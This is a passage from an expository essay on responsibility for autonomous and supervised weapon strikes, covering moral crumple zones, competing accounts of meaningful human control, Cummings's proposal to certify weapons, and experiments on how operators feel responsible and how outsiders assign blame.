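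The same strike could raise both the worry that an operator will be blamed unfairly and the worry about a responsibility gap. If nobody obviously deserves the blame, people who want an answer may settle on whoever was closest to the controls. An army may also find it easier to replace one supervisor than to withdraw a fleet of drones.

Elish also questions the common assurance that a human in the loop can always overrule the automation. In practice, people and machines share control in more complicated ways. The assurance helps create the crumple zone because it means that every time the machine fails, the person who was supposed to catch the failure is also seen to have failed.

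It is easier to blame operators unfairly for attacks they supervise than for attacks they must approve. A supervisor has the formal power to stop every attack, so the army can argue that a human could have prevented any mistake. But other people decide whether the supervisor gets a real chance to use that power, so the supervisor can be blamed for far more than they could control. An operator who must approve each attack can always prevent it by doing nothing, so they usually deserve at least some of the blame for a bad approval.

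An operator who approves an action can still be blamed unfairly, because the recorded button press makes the operator easy to accuse. If commanders expect 50 approvals an hour and reprimand anyone who falls behind, the operator may have little real freedom to refuse, even if the rules allow it.

One way to tell whether a supervisor is fairly accused or is a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure, is to test other trained people under the same conditions. Suppose investigators replay the lorry strike to 20 supervisors who don't know about the mistake, with the same blur and delays and among the same number of ordinary attacks. If 18 of them cancel the strike, the original supervisor probably performed badly. If only two cancel it, punishing that supervisor would do little to prevent a similar strike.

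The inquiries described earlier did not always blame the operators. Neither Patriot inquiry blamed the crew, while McHale criticised both the Predator crew and two command posts over the Uruzgan strike. The operator may be blamed in some cases and nobody in others. Separate experiments have tested whom people tend to blame.

### What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" is meant to prevent both problems by ensuring, before an attack, that somebody will be able to answer for it. Heather Roff, who helped develop the idea, gives its history in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group, coined the phrase in 2013. He called for such control over *individual attacks*, which included enough information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability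 for those who planned and carried out the attack.

How strict the demand is depends on what counts as one attack. If each dive is an attack, an operator has to act before each dive, but if the whole search of the road is one attack, launching the drone might be enough. According to Roff, Moyes used the individual attack to limit weapons in time and space, and he privately called the phrase a political concept that would get states to negotiate. An investigator would get little help from a term this vague, though it may be useful for starting talks.

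Roff and Moyes later described control before, during and after a war. For Roff, control consists of the processes and rules people create, and it has never meant physical control over a weapon. She points out that nobody controls a stone after it leaves the sling. She also thinks insisting on a person at the trigger can lead armies to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon that would kill fewer civilians.

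Roff's account makes it possible to examine the people who designed and tested the drone, trained the supervisor and planned the mission. But nearly every army has processes and rules. An army could follow all of its own procedures, kill the six workers and still claim that its control was meaningful. Roff replies that weapons that fail to meet the rules are impermissible, but the dispute then becomes whether the rules were good enough.

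Amoroso and Tamburrini make a related criticism of the Dutch government's "wider loop", which treats control at the planning stage as sufficient. They accept that this may work for a known target whose surroundings are unlikely to change. It doesn't work for a drone that spends hours looking for targets, because civilians can arrive after the planners have finished.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018. *Tracking* requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts of the situation. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires that person to be at the controls when the weapon fires.

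Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the human must act as a fail-safe when the machine goes wrong, meet the legal conditions for criminal responsibility so that someone can be held accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. To secure these roles, they would require a person to choose the target unless states had agreed on an exception. One exception might allow a person merely to approve the machine's choice in a desert or on the high seas, if no civilians were there. They would accept a veto alone only for weapons that defend against objects such as incoming missiles, partly because automation bias gets worse when a person can only override a decision the machine has already made.

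An early version of the Brimstone, a British missile, could search an area for targets by itself, but the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow this. The Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a person could select the target with a laser. This shows that a military can sometimes add human control when its own rules require it, although the missiles did not face the kind of jamming now common in Ukraine.

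The accounts give different results for the ten-second strike:

| Account of control | Was there meaningful control? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No, if each dive is an attack | Nobody took a positive action before the dive, and the picture gave too little information |
| Roff | It depends on the rules for testing, training and planning | The supervisor's failure is only one part of the process |
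| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No | The system did not respond to the people in the lorry, even if a commander understood the danger |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | A veto is not enough for a search for vehicles near civilians |

Adding an approval button would not solve the problem under most of these accounts. The operator would take a positive action but would still lack information about the lorry. The system would still fail the tracking condition if neither the software nor the operator could detect the workers. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also reject mere approval on this road, because civilians were present. Giving the operator a clear picture and an extra minute might protect the workers better than adding the button.

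Amoroso and Tamburrini's model gives the firmest answer, but it would be difficult to put into practice because states would have to agree on every exception. In the Geneva talks, states have struggled to agree even on whether to negotiate. Without an agreed exception, the model would prohibit a navy from using a supervised automatic gun against missiles, a use that Amoroso and Tamburrini consider acceptable.

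### Certifying the weapon

Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, doubts that control in the last few seconds can be meaningful. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues that a person under time pressure, with lives at stake and too much information to process, is likely to make mistakes. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react.

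One of Cummings's examples is from 1994, when US fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident. Cummings contrasts it with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three journalists. The weapon hit the location it was sent to, but people had chosen that location using faulty maps and a poor review process. She concludes that human control is often most useful when people approve the target, long before a weapon is in the air.

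Cummings therefore proposes *meaningful human certification* at two levels. A senior decision-maker would certify that the target is legitimate and state the conditions for attacking it. Engineers and the armed forces would have to prove that the weapon could identify that target, and respond to changes, better than a person in similar circumstances. She would also end US weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. If a weapon proved better than people, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it.

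In the lorry case, this would shift attention from the supervisor to the people who certified the drone for village roads. It would also prevent an army from using a supervisor in place of reliable software. In 2019 Cummings thought that computer vision was far too unreliable for moving targets, so she wanted to keep people in control of such attacks for the time being. Armies have since used recognition software in combat, but they have published little about how often it selects the wrong target.

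To show with 95% confidence that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle less than once in 200 times, testers would need about 600 independent trials without a mistake. The trials would also have to take place on roads like those where the drone will fly. An enemy who disguises a truck as a farm lorry, or a software update after the tests, could make the results useless. Cummings acknowledges that engineers do not yet know how to predict when such software will fail. Even a certified drone would make some mistakes, so Simpson and Müller's question of how many are acceptable would remain.

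### Whether operators can still judge

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz fears that even a well-tested weapon can damage the judgement of the people around it. She takes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza a further condition for responsibility, that the process by which a person reaches a decision must be their own. An operator who accepts a target because the software suggested it and time was short may not meet this condition, even if they pressed the button themselves.

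Schwarz describes three obstacles to operator responsibility: people tend to defer to machines, they cannot see how the software reached its result, and they have too little time to think. Frequent software updates make the second obstacle worse. Her example is software that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The researchers had deliberately chosen training pictures that would produce this flaw, so the example shows that such errors can happen but not how common they are.

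Her comparison with a human commander is more persuasive. An operator who receives an order to kill often knows something about the commander's training, preferences and prejudices, and can judge whether to question the order. The supervisor in the lorry case sees only a marked vehicle and a countdown, and does not know whether the software reacted to the shape of the cab, a shadow or the colour of the road.

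Schwarz thinks that repeatedly making decisions of this kind could weaken people's moral skills, much as the operators Bainbridge described lost their manual skills. This part of her argument is largely theoretical. The Reaper crews who kept thinking about the people they had killed show that working through a screen doesn't necessarily end moral concern. But those crews judged much more for themselves than a supervisor with ten seconds to decide does. If Schwarz is right, it would be unfair to blame the supervisor most for the lorry, and adding an approval button would change less than its supporters expect.

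In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) puts more emphasis on commanders, arguing that the most pressing ethical danger is that they will use machines as an excuse to give up their responsibility to judge. Fear of fast-moving rivals, especially China, adds to this danger because officers may come to see hesitation as weakness. A commander could say of the lorry strike that the software chose the target and the supervisor raised no objection. Both statements would be true, but the commander also chose the road and accepted the ten-second limit.

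There was also no need to hurry, because the lorry was not attacking anyone. The commander could have allowed the supervisor several minutes or sent a second drone for a clearer picture, though this might have let a military truck get away.

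## Experiments on felt responsibility and assigned blame

After the lorry strike, the supervisor might feel guilty for years or hardly at all, and the public might blame the supervisor, the commander or the software. Any of these reactions could be mistaken. Psychologists have studied felt responsibility and blame, mostly in separate experiments. Some experiments measure how much people feel they caused a result, and others ask outsiders to read about a harm and say who is to blame.

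### Judging the gap between an action and its result

People tend to take credit for successes and play down failures, which can bias operators' answers when researchers ask how responsible they feel. Many researchers therefore use an indirect measure called *intentional binding*. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the time between the two. People usually judge the gap to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when, for example, a magnetic pulse to the brain made their finger move. Researchers often take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing something through one's own action.

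Psychologists disagree about whether the gap seems shorter because people intended the action or only because they believe one event caused the other. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a 2019 review, describes weaker binding partly as a weaker perception of cause and effect. The distinction matters for a supervisor, who may see clearly that the drone's dive killed six people but not feel that they themselves did. Tiredness or distraction could also change time estimates. A sense of agency also differs from a feeling of moral responsibility, since someone who switches on a light feels in control of it without feeling praiseworthy or guilty.

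### Supervising an autopilot

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both direct and indirect measures in a simulated flight. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, watched their aircraft follow a set route. When another aircraft blocked the way, somebody or something had to change the heading. The software always detected the conflict, but four versions divided the rest of the work differently:

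| Version | Chooses the new heading | Dials it in | Presses the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| 2 | Software | Participant | Participant |
| 3 | Software | Software | Participant |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software |

After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, participants received a message indicating whether the manoeuvre had worked and estimated the delay. After nine trials with each version, they also rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre.

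With each step of automation, the estimated delays grew longer and the ratings fell. Leaving aside variation due to other factors, automation accounted for 69% of the variation in the time estimates and 79% in the ratings, though both figures are imprecise because only 13 people took part. At the shortest delay, automation made no significant difference to the time estimates.

The two measures were also correlated within each person, at −0.84 on average. This is weaker support for intentional binding than it looks, because each correlation is calculated from only four points, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will be correlated.

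Version 3 closely resembles approving a drone's only proposal. Participants pressed the same button as in version 1, and nothing happened until they did, yet they felt less responsible. Operators may therefore feel that an approval is less their own decision, even when they have full power to withhold it. The number of options may matter too. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives and the least when they had only one. An operator who picks from a list of targets, as Sharkey prefers, might then feel more responsible than one who approves a single target.

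Berberian and colleagues did not test a veto, because participants in version 4 could only watch. A veto would also be hard to measure with intentional binding, since a supervisor who lets an attack go ahead does not press anything. Participants in version 4 timed the delay from a green light instead of from their own key press, which may explain part of the change between versions 3 and 4.

### Acting under orders

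Crews rarely attack on their own initiative, and an order may weaken the sense of agency as automation does. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*. Two volunteers sat facing each other, and one could press a key to give the other a painful electric shock in exchange for money. In one condition the person at the keyboard chose freely, and in the other an experimenter told them whether to give each shock. A tone followed every key press, and the participant estimated the delay between the two. The volunteers swapped roles halfway through, so both knew how much the shocks hurt.

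The first study compared 39 civilian students with 38 first-year officer cadets in Belgium, all men. The civilians judged the delays to be longer under orders than when they chose freely, which suggests that orders weakened their sense of agency. In an earlier experiment with civilians, which Caspar and colleagues used to plan this one, the average estimate rose from 367 milliseconds under free choice to 426 under orders. The cadets' estimates hardly changed because they were already longer than the civilians' under free choice, which suggests that the cadets had a weaker sense of agency even without orders. It made no difference whether the orders came from an officer in uniform or a scientist in civilian clothes.

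A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates. Only the senior cadets showed the same pattern as the civilians. Caspar and colleagues suggest that military life weakens the sense of agency and that training officers to answer for their decisions restores it.

The evidence for this effect of training is thin, though the effect would be good news for anyone who trains drone crews. The cadets in the first study had only just begun their training, so military life had had little time to change them. Caspar and colleagues found no convincing evidence that personality traits explained the result. In the free-choice condition, the senior cadets differed significantly from the privates but not from the junior cadets, and the privates also had much less education. To show that training caused the change, researchers would have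 to follow the same people over several years. A later brain-imaging study also found a weaker sense of agency under orders, but, according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*, it found no significant difference between civilians and officer cadets.

The person who gives an order does not necessarily feel the responsibility that the subordinate loses. *Only giving orders?* tested people in both roles and found that commanders had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely and acted for themselves. If the same is true of drone strikes, the commander and the operator might each feel that the other did it.

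### Cadets as drone operators

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) studied these questions on a simulated battlefield in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*. Thirty-one Belgian cadets acted as drone operators and watched a grid of 2,500 squares. Each grey square stood for ten allied soldiers, and a white square stood for an enemy. If the cadet left an enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill allies nearby. Depending on the condition, the software gave no help, pointed out the enemy and the risk, or recommended a decision, but the cadet always made the final choice.

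In a later study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets acted as drone operators with support from aggressive software, support from cautious software, or no support. The software's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, which fits the research on automation bias. The cadets said they felt less responsible with either kind of software, but the indirect measure pointed to a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult cases.

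These results need not conflict, because one concerns whether software was present and the other how difficult the case was. But they show that the two measures can respond to different things, so an army that tested a new display with only one measure might wrongly conclude that its operators felt fully responsible.

### Who gets blamed for launching or cancelling

Outsiders' opinions are easier to study, because researchers can change one detail of a story and compare the answers. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, uses a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the blast would endanger a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then launches the strike or cancels it. In the first study, 720 people recruited online each read one version and rated the blame from 0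 to 100.

Overall, participants blamed cancelling more than launching, and this gap was about 14 points wider for the human pilot than for the machines. In a second study of 549 people, which compared the pilot with the AI, the gap was about 19 points wider for the pilot. Yet participants held the pilot and the two machines to the same standard, since 80% to 83% thought each should launch.

Malle and colleagues think people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, so launching meant following orders and cancelling meant going against them. In a third study, they told some participants that the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide. The extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, although this change narrowly missed statistical significance.

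A supervisor with a veto is in much the same position as the ordinary pilot, because cancelling means stopping something others have already started. If colleagues and the public blame people for using a veto, supervisors may hesitate to use it, whatever their instructions. But Malle and colleagues chose a case in which cancelling could let a suicide bomber escape. People would probably be more forgiving of a supervisor who cancelled an attack on a lorry that threatened nobody.

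The comparison with machines also leaves out many participants' views, because Malle and colleagues excluded anyone who rejected the idea that a machine could make moral decisions. In the first study, they excluded 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. Most of the excluded participants had given the machine little or no blame.

### Blame shared between a driver and a car

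The closest evidence on supervisors comes from cars. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) and five co-authors asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A person and a machine shared control. One drove, and the other had to monitor the driving and step in after a mistake. In the most relevant cases, the driver made a mistake and the monitor failed to correct it. Across five studies, participants blamed the human more than the machine, but the size of the difference varied enormously:

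| Participants | What they judged | Extra blame for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 786 | A crash after clear errors by both | 16.9 |
| 382 | The same kind of crash | 17.5 |
| 389 | A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 375 | A crash described in a realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 2,000, representative of the US population | A crash described in a realistic news article | 2.6 |

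The first three scores combine blame with ratings of who caused the death. The last study is the best guide to American opinion. Its difference of 2.6 points is too small to matter much in any one case, and is statistically significant mainly because 2,000 people took part.

A comparison in the second study is more troubling for supervised weapons. Participants gave a fully automated car an average blame score of 75.6 for a fatal error. The score fell to 59.5 when the car made the same error and a human monitor on board failed to step in. The monitor's presence reduced the car's blame by about 16 points but did not prevent the crash. This is how a moral crumple zone would arise, though Awad and colleagues only suspect that the pattern extends to military systems.

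The crashes were also simpler than the lorry strike. When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on the one that made it. When they blamed both, they knew the monitor should have acted. They did not have to decide whether seven seconds and a blurred picture had given the monitor a fair chance to act.

### A war crime by a human or an AI

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example of the bombed prisoners into a survey. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The pilot was an experienced human in half the versions and an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the other half. After exclusions, 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany rated the responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

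People found the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They also held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. A difference of 0.7 means that a randomly chosen person who read about the AI would give the general a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read about the human pilot roughly 69% of the time.

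Some of the responsibility therefore moved from the pilot to the general, and their combined average stayed about the same. But participants still held the general who sent the AI less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb himself, and they assigned the rest of the responsibility to the AI. The AI's average rating was above the middle of the scale, although Sparrow had expected people to balk at holding a machine morally responsible. This willingness to blame software would help any commander who, as Filler fears, used a machine as an excuse.

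### Experiments that are still missing

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have compared how responsible people feel, or how much others blame them, when they approve attacks and when they can only veto them. None seems to have tested how the quality of the operator's view affects felt responsibility or blame.

Some studies address closely related questions. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, designed three kinds of team that gave software different amounts of freedom in moral decisions. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army paper from 2026, compared decisions to shoot with and without software that helps people interpret what they see. The software made no significant difference in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes, but an operator with a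 blurred picture has much less reason to trust theirs. The study mainly examined what people chose, not how responsible they felt. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people judge cause, blame and foreseeability when AI is one link in a chain of events that ends in harm.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run as a survey. Participants could read a version of the lorry strike in which the operator either had to approve the strike or could veto it, and saw either a clear or a blurred picture. They would then rate how much they blame the operator, the commander and the manufacturer. Researchers would need about 175 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions. Measuring what operators feel would be harder, because no one can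 ethically recreate a real strike.

### Why feeling and opinion do not settle desert

People can feel more responsible than they are, as the Reaper pilot Johnny did, or less responsible. A weak sense of agency should not count as an excuse, because the operators who had become most used to killing would then be the least to blame.

Researchers don't yet know whether people with a stronger sense of agency behave better. Caspar and colleagues wanted to know whether a stronger sense of agency helps people resist wrongful orders, but almost nobody in their experiments disobeyed.

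The weakness of public opinion is that it can shift for reasons unrelated to fault. In a study by Awad and colleagues, participants blamed a car less for the same error when a person was also on board. Participants in Malle and colleagues' study may have blamed a pilot less because he was following orders, although soldiers have a legal duty to refuse unlawful ones. Even consistent opinion across countries doesn't show that people are right. Kneer and Christen point out that a philosopher who thinks commanders are responsible for their weapons will welcome the finding that people blame the general. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps will see the same finding as evidence that people blame the innocent.

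Public opinion still affects what happens to operators. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when a driver had also made a mistake. A military court or a minister under pressure might likewise be too lenient with a weapon's designers when its operator had also made a mistake.

Operators' feelings of responsibility could also mislead designers. Berberian and colleagues' results suggest that operators would feel more responsible if they had to enter each target by hand before pressing the button. But if the image were still blurred and they still had little time, they would be no better at recognising farm workers, and would feel worse after killing them.
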